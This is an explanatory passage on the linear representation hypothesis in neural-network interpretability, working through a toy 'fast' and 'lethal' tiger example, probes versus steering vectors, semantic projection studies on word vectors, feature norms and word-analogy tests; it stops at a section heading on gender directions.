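# Features as directions: how neural networks may represent concepts as combinations of vectors

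## What it means for a feature to be a direction

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that an artificial neural network represents properties of its input as directions in the space of its internal numbers. It belongs to interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, and most recent work on it concerns language models. On this view, a language model represents "tiger" as a combination of directions rather than in a single slot. The combination includes a lot of a "fast" direction and a "lethal" direction, and some amount of many others. If that is right, researchers can read a property out of a network with a simple weighted sum and change it by adding a vector, which is a large part of the hypothesis's appeal.

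A concept is something a person could name, such as tiger, Tuesday or the Golden Gate Bridge. A feature is a property of the input that a network's internal state supposedly encodes, such as danger or being in French. The two overlap, since people can name danger too, but a network may also encode properties that nobody has a word for.

### The numbers inside a network

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. The list (2, 1) is a vector with two coordinates, and it can be drawn on graph paper as an arrow from the origin to the point two steps right and one step up. Language models use vectors with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. We can't draw these, but their lengths and the angles between them work the same way.

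Adding two vectors means adding their matching coordinates, and scaling a vector means multiplying every coordinate by the same number. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, so the dot product of (2, 1) and (3, 4) is 6 + 4 = 10. Two vectors at right angles have a dot product of zero. If a direction has length one, the dot product of a vector with it measures how far the vector extends in that direction. This number is the vector's projection onto the direction, and researchers usually use it to measure how much of a feature is present.

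A neuron is one unit of a network layer. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs (a dot product again), applies a simple non-linear function and passes on the result. An activation vector is the list of numbers at one place in a network while it processes one input. Word vectors, or embeddings, are simpler and older. A model assigns each word one list of numbers, which is the same in every sentence. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the word's embedding is only a starting point. Each layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, so by the later layers the vector at "tiger" depends on the sentence around it. The claim that "tiger contains danger" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify which vector we mean.

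A direction need not line up with any one coordinate, just as north-east is a direction in a city whose streets all run north or east. There is no reason to expect the individual coordinates of a word vector to mean anything. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that if you apply a reversible linear transformation to every word vector, and the reverse transformation to the weights that read those vectors, the model computes exactly what it did before, even though the coordinates are all different. They say the same is true of the residual stream. Layers of neurons are different because each neuron applies its non-linear function to its own coordinate, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with single neurons. Often they still don't, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network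 stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles.

### From microfeatures to directions

The idea that a concept is a pattern of smaller ingredients is decades older than the hypothesis. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) distinguished local representations, which give each entity its own unit, from distributed ones, which represent each entity as a pattern of activity over many units. In a distributed representation, each unit takes part in the patterns of many entities and, when active, stands for what they called a "microfeature".

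Their main argument for the distributed scheme was generalization. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. It stores this fact by adjusting the connections from the units in the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern shares many of those units, so the network's predictions about gorillas also change, without any extra mechanism. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, it adjusts the connections from the units that all apes share, and the liking for onions comes to depend on the units that distinguish chimpanzees. A weakness of early demonstrations of this kind, which *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* acknowledges, was that the experimenter had to choose suitably similar patterns for similar concepts.

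Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, turned this picture into a general theory of cognition. He proposed that the numbers in a network correspond to fine-grained features below the level of the concepts people consciously use, and that what a traditional theory treats as one symbol is a large number of these "subsymbols". This is less optimistic than the tiger example, where the ingredients, speed and danger, are everyday concepts. For Smolensky, as for Hinton and colleagues, the elementary ingredient was the activity of one unit, whereas in the present hypothesis it can be any direction.

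Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, separates two ideas that the phrase "distributed representation" had covered, composition and superposition. In composition, a network represents a green square by combining a "green" feature with a "square" feature, and it can reuse both elsewhere. Composition excited machine learning researchers in 2013, when they found that word vectors had directions for properties such as gender and plural. Elhage and colleagues gave the idea its current formulation in 2022, and the term "linear representation hypothesis" then spread quickly. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, searched Google Scholar for the exact term and found five papers up to the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025, including 447 from 2025. The earliest, from 1976, was about a different subject, whether people picture numbers along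 an imaginary line.

### The claim as an equation

In the formulation of Elhage and colleagues, each feature has its own direction, and on any given input it has a strength. The network's state is the sum:

activation vector ≈ (strength₁ × direction₁) + (strength₂ × direction₂) + (strength₃ × direction₃) + …

Only this last step, from strengths to vector, has to be linear. The strengths can depend on the input in complicated, nonlinear ways. For example, a network couldn't detect sarcasm in a paragraph by taking a weighted sum of its letters.

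The equation and the discussion around it combine three claims. The first is that a feature has a single strength, so danger varies along one scale from none to a lot. The second is that a projection, or some other weighted sum, can recover that strength from the vector. The third and strongest is that the whole vector is the sum of its features, with little left over. Evidence for one claim may not support another. Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a feature from activation vectors by a weighted sum, and it identifies dangerous animals very well. This result supports the second claim, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the tiger vector decomposes into features.

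Elhage and colleagues give several reasons to expect networks to store features linearly. They point out that linear operations make up the vast majority of a network's computation. A neuron that matches its input against a template responds more strongly the better the match, so its response gives the feature a strength. A neuron in the next layer first computes a weighted sum, so it can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step, while a feature in some other format would need several layers. Elhage and colleagues also mention generalization, much as Hinton and colleagues did in the onion example. These are good reasons to think linear storage is convenient for a network, but they don't show that training always produces it. Elhage and colleagues accept that non-linear storage is possible, though they expect it to be inefficient.

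The word "feature" is the less precise part of the equation. If a feature can be any function of the input, then "cat plus car" is a feature, and the hypothesis loses most of its content. If a feature has to be something people understand, the definition rules out, say, a chemical structure that a protein-predicting network represents but chemists haven't discovered. Elhage and colleagues defined a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they admit that this is slightly circular. Researchers have not generally agreed on any later definition.

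### Fast, lethal and tiger

A toy example with two dimensions and made-up numbers shows how composing a vector differs from reading it. Let the direction for fast be (1, 0) and the direction for lethal be (0.6, 0.8). Both have length one, and the angle between them is about 53 degrees, so they overlap. The overlap is reasonable because many lethal animals are fast.

Now build a tiger out of 0.8 units of fast and 0.9 units of lethal:

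0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8 + 0.54, 0.72) = (1.34, 0.72)

If we read the features back by projecting the tiger onto each direction, both readings are far too high, because each direction picks up part of the other feature. The reading is 1.34 for fast and 1.34 × 0.6 + 0.72 × 0.8 = 1.38 for lethal. The dot product of the two directions is 0.6, so the fast reading includes an extra 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 from lethal, and the lethal reading includes an extra 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from fast.

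The tiger's vector still determines the correct strengths. Only lethal contributes to the second coordinate, so its strength must be 0.72 ÷ 0.8 = 0.9. Lethal therefore contributes 0.54 to the first coordinate, and subtracting that from 1.34 leaves 0.8 for fast. A single dot product can also give each strength. The dot product of the tiger's vector with (1, −0.75) is 1.34 − 0.54 = 0.8, the strength of fast, and its dot product with (0, 1.25) is 0.9, the strength of lethal. This works because each of these two vectors has a dot product of 1 with its own feature's direction and 0 with the other feature's direction.

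Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, build a theory on this difference. Every feature has a representation vector, which the network adds in, and a probe vector, which reads the feature out. They call the first claim linear representation and the second linear accessibility. To read a feature cleanly, they require its probe vector to be nearly at right angles to the other features' representation vectors. The representation vectors may overlap one another heavily. In the tiger example, each probe vector sits about 37 degrees away from the direction it reads. Garg and colleagues construct cases where a feature's probe and representation vectors are almost at right angles to each other and the reading still works to within a small error, although this cannot happen if all the vectors must have a length near one.

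The phrase "the lethal direction" is ambiguous because a feature can be stored as part of a sum of vectors without being readable by a weighted sum. Garg and colleagues calculate how many more neurons it takes to make features readable this way. When at most *k* features out of a long list are active at once, the number of neurons needed to recover them grows roughly in proportion to *k* if any decoding method is allowed. If the decoder has to be a weighted sum, the number grows roughly with the square of *k*.

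Researchers also often accept a weaker kind of reading. We can add two more animals to the toy space: a hare, which is fast but harmless, and a stonefish, a venomous fish that mostly lies still on the seabed.

| Animal | True fast | True lethal | Vector | Fast by plain projection | Fast by probe vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.8 | 0.9 | (1.34, 0.72) | 1.34 | 0.8 |
| Hare | 0.7 | 0 | (0.70, 0) | 0.70 | 0.7 |
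| Stonefish | 0.1 | 0.9 | (0.64, 0.72) | 0.64 | 0.1 |

A classifier with a cut-off at 0.67 on the plain projection would sort all three animals correctly into fast and slow, even though the projection's reading for the stonefish is more than six times too high. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) formally distinguishes between features that a flat boundary can separate and features whose value a weighted sum plus a constant recovers with small error on every input. A later layer can combine features of the second kind, but separability alone doesn't guarantee this, so high probe accuracy on its own is weaker evidence than it looks.

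A probe can succeed even when the feature is not one of the components that make up the vector. Olah gives the example of a network with one neuron for every pairing of colour and shape, such as red circle, red square and blue circle. A probe for "red" will work perfectly, since it only has to add up the neurons for the red things. But the network represents only unrelated pairings and has no feature for red itself.

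The difference between adding a feature and reading it also matters in experiments. In steering, researchers add a direction to a model's activations and check whether the output changes as expected. Suppose someone doubles the second coordinate of every vector in the toy space and halves the weights that read it, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The lethal direction becomes (0.6, 1.6), but its probe vector must shrink to (0, 0.625) to still give 0.9 for the tiger. For this reason, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a steering vector and a probe are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. The change also widens the angle between fast and lethal from 53 degrees to about 69, so the angle between two features depends on the choice of coordinates unless something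 in the architecture fixes the geometry. Yao and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that results about one claim don't automatically support another.

### Addition and scaling

Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, came to think that its definition conflated two claims. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he separates the idea that features are one-dimensional from the idea that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and uses "linear" only for the second. On this account, a representation is linear if it has two properties. The first is that features combine by addition, so the network represents fast and lethal together by adding their vectors. The second is that the network represents more or less of a feature by scaling that feature's vector. If the tiger's lethal strength falls from 0.9 to 0.45, lethal's contribution shrinks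 from (0.54, 0.72) to (0.27, 0.36) and keeps its direction.

Olah's definition does not require a feature to be one-dimensional. A feature could occupy a plane, as the days of the week seem to, and still add and scale properly. Olah thinks interpretability research could accommodate such features with little change, but a failure of addition or scaling would send it "back to the drawing board". He leaves open whether a linear function should also recover a feature's intensity, up to some noise. He therefore defines features mainly by how a network composes vectors and treats reading them as a separate matter, which fits the tiger arithmetic.

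The scaling property is the easier one to violate. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes features that mark the presence of something from features that encode a value. For example, a network might store the cosine of an angle along a direction. Doubling a stored 0.5 gives 1.0, which changes the angle from 60 degrees to 0 instead of representing the same angle more intensely. Doubling 0.8 gives 1.6, which is not the cosine of any angle. A probe could read such a feature accurately, but the feature would still fail Olah's test. The paper reports signs that some trained networks use features like this, and treats them as a possible exception to linearity.

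### Some features or all of them

The hypothesis is usually divided into a weak form, that some of the features a network uses are linear directions, and a strong form, that all of them are. One solid counterexample would refute the strong form, and Lee and colleagues list several candidates, including an older type of language network that stores the position of a word in a sequence as a set of concentric layers. The list of supporting cases is longer and includes sentiment, political leaning and the latitude and longitude of places, but even many such cases would not establish the strong form.

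The weak form has the opposite problem, because almost no evidence could count against it. If a feature turns out not to be linear, a defender can reply that the weak form only claims that some features are. Lee and colleagues therefore doubt that it should be called a hypothesis, even though it is the version meant in most papers. Positive results are also hard to generalize. Two studies of "gender" may be about different things, such as the difference between "king" and "queen" in one and a model's assumptions about nurses in the other. Models also go out of date, and a finding about one may not hold for its successor. Much of the literature assumes the hypothesis without testing it, to justify using linear tools.

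Some researchers recommend specifying the model, the location inside it, the feature and the dataset when claiming that a feature is a direction, rather than asking whether features are directions in general. The location matters because the mathematical arguments for linear structure mostly apply to a model's last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Nobody has fully explained this mismatch. The feature also matters because, in two language models, researchers found a linear relation between countries and their capitals, which often occur together in text, but none between companies and their chief executives, which rarely do.

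A claim should also say whether the feature is merely readable or the model uses it. Lee and colleagues call readability "representation formation" and define it as the existence of weights *W* and a constant *b* such that *W* × activation + *b* matches the feature's true value, with an average error over the dataset below a tolerance fixed in advance. Use further requires that the model's output change in the corresponding way when an experimenter alters the feature's representation.

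In the tiger example, the claim that danger is readable might be that a weighted sum of the activations at the middle layer of a particular model predicts, within a stated error, how dangerous people rate each animal in a particular collection of sentences. The claim that the model uses this feature would require an intervention. If we lower the weighted sum at the word "tiger" and change nothing else, the model should become less likely to continue the story with people running away. If the story doesn't change, danger was readable at that word, but the experiment gives no evidence that the model used it.

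## Reading a tiger's speed and danger from word vectors

Word vectors are the simplest place to test the hypothesis, because each word has the same vector in every sentence. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) tested whether these vectors order animals by size, danger and speed as people do, and ran similar tests on cities, sports, clothing and other categories. They used GloVe, a program that learns a vector for each word only from how often it occurs near other words. Each vector had 300 coordinates, and the training text was about 42 billion words from the web.

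### Building a scale from opposite words

The method, semantic projection, starts with ordinary adjectives. For danger, Grand and colleagues chose three words for one end of the scale (dangerous, deadly, threatening) and three for the other (safe, harmless, calm). Subtracting each word at the safe end from each word at the dangerous end gives nine difference vectors, and the average of the nine is the danger direction. Averaging each set of three first gives the same result:

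danger direction = average(dangerous, deadly, threatening) − average(safe, harmless, calm)

An animal's danger score is the dot product of its word vector with this direction. The size scale works the same way, with large, big and huge at one end and small, little and tiny at the other. In the paper's illustration, tiger and horse are close together on the size scale because the animals are similar in size. They should be far apart on the danger scale, because people think horses are much less dangerous than tigers. The ordinary distance between two word vectors can't show this difference, since it gives only one overall measure of similarity.

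The subtraction is needed because the vector for "deadly" encodes more than danger. It presumably also reflects that the word is an adjective, how common it is and what kind of text it appears in. Suppose "deadly" is *u* + *d*, where *d* is the danger part and *u* is everything else, and "harmless" is roughly *u* − *d*. Subtracting the second from the first cancels *u* and leaves roughly 2*d*. But any other difference between the two sets of words remains. "Calm" differs from "deadly" in liveliness as well as danger, so the danger direction probably includes some liveliness too.

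The nine differences used to define a scale share a direction, but only loosely. On average, each one is about 57 degrees from the mean of the other eight. A difference from one scale is about 85 degrees, nearly a right angle, from the mean direction of another scale. A single pair of opposites would therefore not be a reliable guide to the direction for its feature.

### How well the scales match people's ratings

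Grand and colleagues had nine categories and 17 features, which makes 153 possible pairs. Many of these are meaningless, such as sports by size, so they kept the 56 that seemed sensible to them or to a group of volunteers. They later dropped four because the raters hardly agreed with one another. For each of the remaining 52 pairs, 25 people rated every item on a slider whose ends were labeled with the same words that defined the scale in the vector space. Most categories had 50 items, and animals had 34.

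They compared the scores with the average ratings in two ways. One was the correlation, which is 1 when the scores and ratings lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The other was the share of item pairs that had the same order in the scores as in the ratings. Guessing would give 50%.

Across the 52 pairs of category and feature, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.47, and the median share of items ordered the same way as in the ratings, compared two at a time, was 65%. Thirty-two of the 52 results were statistically significant on both measures. The correlation was highest for first names by gender, at 0.94, and lowest for cities by cost, at −0.15. Disagreement among the raters explains little of the mismatch, because the average ratings from one half of the raters typically correlated at 0.94 with those from the other half. Adjusting for this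 noise raises the median correlation only to 0.52, so a typical scale captures about a quarter of the variation it could have captured.

Using only one end of the scale lowered the median correlation to 0.06, and even choosing the better end for each pair did worse than subtracting one end from the other. *Semantic projection*, an earlier version of the study by Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), reported median correlations of 0.18 using only words that mean more of the feature and 0 using only words that mean less of it.

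The results for animals vary widely by feature:

| Feature of animals | Correlation with ratings | Item pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Wetness | 0.79 | 76% |
| Gender | 0.70 | 73% |
| Size | 0.67 | 74% |
| Danger | 0.60 | 70% |
| Speed | 0.36 | 62% |
| Intelligence | 0.08 | 55% |
| Weight | 0.07 | 51% |
| Loudness | −0.08 | 48% |

Wetness, gender, size and danger are significant on both measures, and the other four features are significant on neither. So for the tiger that is "fast" and "lethal", the evidence from GloVe is good for "lethal" and weak for "fast". Danger also worked in all six categories Grand and colleagues tried, with correlations from 0.38 for sports to 0.79 for weather. Speed failed in both categories they tried, and the correlation for sports was only 0.03.

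The result for weight is odd because large animals are generally heavy, so vectors that order animals well by size should contain most of what is needed to order them by weight. The most likely cause is the choice of words used to define the scale. "Light", for example, also applies to lamps and colours, and such other meanings could distort the scale. A failed scale therefore doesn't show that the feature is missing from the vectors. A linear probe trained on people's weight ratings could search for any weighted sum that fits them. Semantic projection doesn't use ratings until the final comparison, so its successes are more impressive than a probe's, but its failures are weaker evidence that a feature is missing.

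A few extreme items, such as whales and mice, might account for the successful correlations. To test this, Grand and colleagues removed the ten items with the most extreme ratings from each of the 32 significant cases, and the median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. The raters also agreed less about the remaining items, and the scales lost no more accuracy than expected from this lower agreement. With other models, the median correlation was 0.41 for FastText and 0.33 for word2vec, two other programs that learn one vector per word. It was 0.42 for BERT and 0.26 for ELMo, early language models whose vectors depend on the sentence.

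The correlation stays the same if every danger score is doubled or increased by 10, so it can't show that the vector for "tiger" contains a definite amount of danger. The score is also a plain projection, so it may include part of any feature that overlaps with danger, as happened in the toy example with fast and lethal. Semantic projection therefore supports only the claim that some features can be roughly read along a direction.

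### Scales that overlap

Rating words between pairs of opposites is much older than word vectors. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues developed the semantic differential, in which people rate words on scales such as warm–cold, soft–hard and ugly–beautiful. Many of the scales were correlated. For example, people tended to rate soft things as kind and strong things as big. The researchers could therefore reduce ratings on dozens of scales to three dimensions with little loss: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Studies in many countries found similar dimensions.

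Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same overlaps in a language model. They compared the input embeddings of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated words from one of the classic studies. They derived each scale from ten pairs of opposites. Across 301 words and 28 scales, the correlations between projections and ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. When people's ratings on two scales went together, the two directions in the model also tended to point the same way. In the 12-billion-parameter model, these two measures of how related the scales are had a correlation of 0.76.

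They then reduced the 28 scales to the three directions along which the words varied most. The first was evaluation, as it was for people. The second was closer to vibrancy than to potency, with "plain" at one end and "spicy" at the other. The third resembled activity, and its most extreme words included "rapid" and "danger" at one end and "calm" and "slow" at the other. Speed and danger therefore share a component in these embeddings, much as fast and lethal overlap in the toy example. This is another reason to suspect that a danger scale with "calm" at its safe end also partly measures liveliness.

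Removing these overlaps would let each scale measure only its own feature. Kozlowski and colleagues tried whitening, a standard transformation that stretches and squeezes the space until the word vectors spread out equally in all directions. The correlations with human ratings fell by about 20% on average, which they take as evidence that the overlaps carry meaning. That seems right for predicting ratings, since people's judgments of speed and danger overlap too. But someone who wants to know how fast a model represents a tiger to be, separately from how dangerous, needs a reading that excludes the overlap, even if it matches the ratings less well.

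Grand and colleagues, by contrast, had described their scales as effectively at right angles. The two findings are compatible. Their figure is an average over many features, most of which have little to do with each other, such as wetness and political leaning. In the Gemma embeddings, too, many pairs of scales were almost at right angles, while a large share had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. (The cosine is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one.)

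Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, repeated the test on activation vectors from deeper inside language models. They used two open Llama 3 models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. For each of 360 words, they gave the models four prompts, such as a request to define the word. They took the activation vectors from layer 8 of the small model and layer 40 of the large one, and averaged them over each prompt and then over the four prompts. Across 32 scales, the correlation between the projections and human ratings ranged from more than 0.3 on the worst scale to more than 0.8 on the best. The smaller model did slightly better.

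These correlations look stronger than those from GloVe, but they come from an easier test. The 360 words came from many parts of life and included "army" and "city", while Grand and colleagues compared animals only with other animals. Ranking 34 animals by danger is harder than telling that an army is more dangerous than a chair. Averaging over a whole prompt also makes the vector reflect how the model processes a request about the word, which may bring out associations that would be weaker in an ordinary sentence.

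Kozlowski and Boutyline also tested whether the overlaps affect what a model does. They asked the models which of two opposites they associated with each word. They then added a scale's direction, at about a third of the activation vector's length, to the activation vectors at that word and asked again. In their illustration, pushing "piano" towards beautiful makes the model more likely to choose "soft" for it too. The size of such side effects followed the cosine between the two scales. The side effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but so was the effect on the intended scale, so the larger model seems harder to steer in general. If the same holds for speed and danger, pushing "tiger" towards fast would usually push it towards lethal as well.

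### Dimensions from choosing the odd one out

In all these studies, a researcher decides which scales to test. Another method infers the dimensions from people's simple choices. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes a task in which people see photographs of three objects and pick the one least like the other two. The third object provides context for comparing the other two. People might group tomato with milk when the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.

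A computer then gives each of 1,854 objects a list of numbers, none negative and most close to zero. It adjusts the lists until they predict the choices. The predicted similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists, and the chance that people keep a pair together is proportional to *e* raised to that similarity. Suppose each list had only two numbers, one for animal and one for danger, with a tiger at (1, 0.8), a rabbit at (1, 0) and a rifle at (0, 1). The dot products are 1 for tiger and rabbit, 0.8 for tiger and rifle, and 0 for rabbit and rifle. The rifle would then be the odd one out about 46% of the time, the rabbit 37% and the tiger 17%.

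There are 1.06 billion possible sets of three, far too many to collect people's choices for all of them. Hebart and colleagues (2020) used 1.46 million choices, according to *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. They found 49 dimensions, which predicted new choices almost as well as the variation between people allows. A later dataset of between 4.5 and 5 million choices gave 66 dimensions. The number therefore depends partly on the amount of data, although the researchers estimated that it would level off at 67 or 68.

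A person still has to name the dimensions after the computer finds them. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), the labels for the 66 human dimensions include "animal-related", "transportation-related or movement-related" and "weapon-related or danger-related", along with simple visual ones such as "red" and "tubular". Danger and movement therefore emerge without anyone asking about them, but danger is grouped with weapons and movement with transportation, so neither dimension is quite what one would choose to describe a tiger.

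Du and colleagues (2025) gave the task to language models. Their study, summarized in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), analyzed 4.7 million choices by people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. Each group's choices yielded 66 dimensions. The models' dimensions were mostly easy to interpret and aligned strongly with people's, and with activity in brain regions that respond to faces and places.

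The 66 dimensions come from the models' answers, and the fitting procedure expresses any set of answers as non-negative dimensions. Good predictions therefore show that a short list of features can summarize the behaviour, but not where, or whether, the network stores those features as directions. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) addresses that question more directly, because it computes the odd one out from the similarities between vectors taken from language models. Those vectors predicted human choices less accurately than the ceiling of about 68%, which is set by how often people agree with one another.

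The same limit applies to studies that ask a model for ratings. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 4,442 words and found close agreement on attributes such as emotion, but less on sensory and movement attributes. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), five models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 rated 766 words, and the larger models' ratings were closer to people's, though not equally on every attribute. Both studies measured only the models' ratings, and a network could rate tigers as fast without representing speed as a direction.

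### Listing features and adding them up

A more direct way to find the features of a concept is to ask people to list them. Researchers call a collection of such features a set of feature norms. Ken McRae and colleagues published the best-known set in 2005, covering 541 living and non-living things. Their instructions, which Reuter quotes in *Salient semantics* (2024), gave "duck" as an example, with features such as "waddles", "lays eggs", "has webbed feet" and "is edible".

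McRae and colleagues split compound answers, so that "has four wheels" also counted as "has wheels", and kept a feature only if at least five of 30 people listed it. Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013), in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*, used a similar procedure for 638 concepts. In their preliminary count for "turtle", 23 of the 30 people wrote that it has a shell and seven that it is slow. Only one wrote that it is not dangerous, so a cut-off of five would remove that feature. The lists record what comes to mind, so they leave out much of what people know. Reuter points out that hardly anyone lists "has a kidney" for humans, because it doesn't distinguish them from other animals.

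Researchers can use feature norms to test the strongest part of the hypothesis, that a concept's vector is the sum of its features' vectors. In *Feature2Vec*, Derby, Miller and Devereux (2019) learned a vector in the GloVe space for each of the 2,526 features in the McRae norms. They trained each feature vector to have a high dot product with the vectors of words it applied to and a low one with others. They used 400 of the concepts for training and the other 141 for testing. For each test word, they averaged the vectors of its listed features and looked for the word vectors nearest to that average. The same method could produce a vector for "unicorn" from the features of a horse plus "is white", "has a horn" and "is fantastical".

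The right word was the nearest one about 5% of the time and among the nearest 20 about 61% of the time. With the norms of Devereux and colleagues, the figures were 4% and 76%. A sum of features is therefore usually close to the right word's vector, but closer to some other word's. This is evidence against the idea that listable features make up the whole vector, but it isn't decisive, because the lists are incomplete, a plain average gives every feature equal weight, and the feature vectors were trained to tell concepts apart rather than to add up to them. Fitting the vectors and weights to reproduce each word would probably bring the sums closer.

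Derby and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, predicting a word's features from its vector. On new words they recovered 35% of the listed features with the McRae norms and 44% with the other set. For "dragon", which was not among the training or test words, the top ten predictions included "is dangerous", "has claws" and "does fly", but also both "is big" and "is small".

### The tiger that has lost its stripes

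Even if a better method recovered every feature that people list for tigers, there would be a philosophical objection to calling the result the concept of a tiger. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that typical features don't define words for natural kinds. If "tiger" meant "large, fierce, striped cat with four legs", then a tame tiger, a three-legged tiger or a tiger born without stripes would be a contradiction in terms, but all three would be tigers. The features aren't sufficient either, because a reptile that looked and behaved exactly like a tiger would not be a tiger.

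On their view, the word refers to whatever belongs to the same kind as the animals to which people originally applied it. Biology determines what that kind is, but speakers can use the word correctly while knowing little of that biology, as they did long before anyone had heard of DNA. Putnam also concluded that what goes on inside a speaker's head doesn't determine what the speaker's words refer to. He imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. The planet's inhabitants might associate all the same things with the word "water" as we do and still refer to a different substance. Likewise, two communities could produce texts with the same statistics, and so the same word vectors, about different substances.

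Reuter distinguishes several relations between a feature and a concept that the tiger example doesn't separate. Sharks are necessarily fish. All of them have between five and seven pairs of gills, but they might evolve more, so that feature is universal without being necessary. Being predatory is typical, since most sharks are. Attacking humans is not typical, since hardly any sharks do it, but it is highly salient, meaning that people readily associate it with sharks. Because word vectors are learned from what people write, they might well place sharks higher on a danger scale than attack statistics would justify. Comparing the scale with people's ratings wouldn't reveal this, because the raters have the same associations.

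The usual reply to Kripke and Putnam is that a vector can encode what is typical or salient without defining anything. The hypothesis concerns how a network stores information, and a network can store "tigers are usually striped" as a direction whether or not stripes are essential to tigers. According to Reuter, Putnam himself took a prototype (a picture of the typical member) to be part of a word's meaning, even though it doesn't determine what the word refers to. Typical features are also useful for much of what language models do. For example, the prototype will help a model continue a story about an escaped tiger more than the genetics of tigers will.

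I think the reply succeeds, but it gives up some of what made the example attractive.

 

A network associates speed and danger with tigers, but no list of such associations, however long, is an analysis of what a tiger is. The network also needs something besides these typical features to keep track of an animal's kind. A reader of a story about a tame, three-legged, stripeless tiger still knows that the animal is a tiger. A model that follows the story must be able to represent the animal as less dangerous and without stripes while still representing it as a tiger.

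Feature norms are a poor guide to what that something might be. Devereux and colleagues left features such as "is a bird" out of their reported analyses, following normal practice in research on concepts. Those features are the closest thing in the lists to the necessary features that philosophers look for. Word vectors seem to contain this information. Derby and colleagues cite earlier work in which such vectors were better at predicting that an apple is a fruit than that it is red or round. Membership of a broad category like fruit could be one more feature in the sum. Being a tiger is harder to treat this way, because a "tiger" direction would bring back the single slot that the sum of features was meant to replace.

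## Directions between word pairs such as king and queen

The danger scale is an average of nine differences between words, because a single pair of opposites gives an unreliable direction. The most famous result about word vectors, however, uses only one difference. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013), Mikolov, Yih and Zweig took the vector for "king" from an early neural language model, subtracted the vector for "man", added the one for "woman" and got a vector close to the one for "queen". If the difference between "man" and "woman" matches the difference between "king" and "queen", then gender adds to a word's vector independently of royalty, just as danger is assumed to add independently in the tiger example.

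### The analogy test

The result became a standard test. The question "man is to woman as king is to what?" gives a target vector, king − man + woman. The computer's answer is the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the target. With made-up numbers, the target might be:

(6, 1, 2) − (1, 1, 4) + (1, 3, 4) = (6, 3, 2)

| Word | Vector | Cosine with the target |
|---|---|---|
| King | (6, 1, 2) | 0.96 |
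| Queen | (5, 5, 1) | 0.94 |
| Prince | (5, 1, 4) | 0.90 |
| Woman | (1, 3, 4) | 0.64 |
| Man | (1, 1, 4) | 0.57 |

Suppose the word nearest to king − man + woman is "king", and "queen" is second. The usual scoring rule excludes the three words in the question, so "queen" counts as the answer. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found that with real word vectors, one of the question words is usually the nearest, and that accuracy drops sharply if those words are allowed as answers. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found that the method works mainly when the right answer is already close to the question words.

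The arithmetic still helps in the toy example, because the word nearest to "king" alone is "prince", not "queen". It helps less for other relations. Linzen showed that for singulars and plurals, returning the nearest neighbour of one of the words in the question does well, since the nearest neighbour of "car" is often "cars".

This kind of test can also miss a real regularity. In the toy example, the step from "king" to "queen" is (−1, 4, −1), and the step from "man" to "woman" is (0, 2, 0). The two steps give nearly the same direction for gender, only about 19 degrees apart, but the royal one is about twice as long, so the target falls short of "queen". The score therefore depends both on whether the steps are parallel and on which words happen to be close together.

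Mikolov and colleagues used their vectors to answer about 40% of their grammatical questions correctly. According to Lee and colleagues, GloVe later scored 75% on analogy questions but below 30% on BATS, a larger collection that Gladkova and colleagues published in 2016. BATS covers 40 relations evenly, including word formation and relations between things and their parts, while the older standard test relied heavily on countries and their capitals. A constant step therefore describes some relations well but many others poorly.

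Irrelevant differences between the words account for some of the error. Li, Michaud and colleagues (*The Geometry of Concepts*) looked for parallelograms like the one formed by man, woman, king and queen among directions that a separate network had learned from a language model's activations. The shapes came much closer to exact parallelograms after the researchers removed directions for irrelevant properties such as word length.

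### Finding a gender direction and removing it

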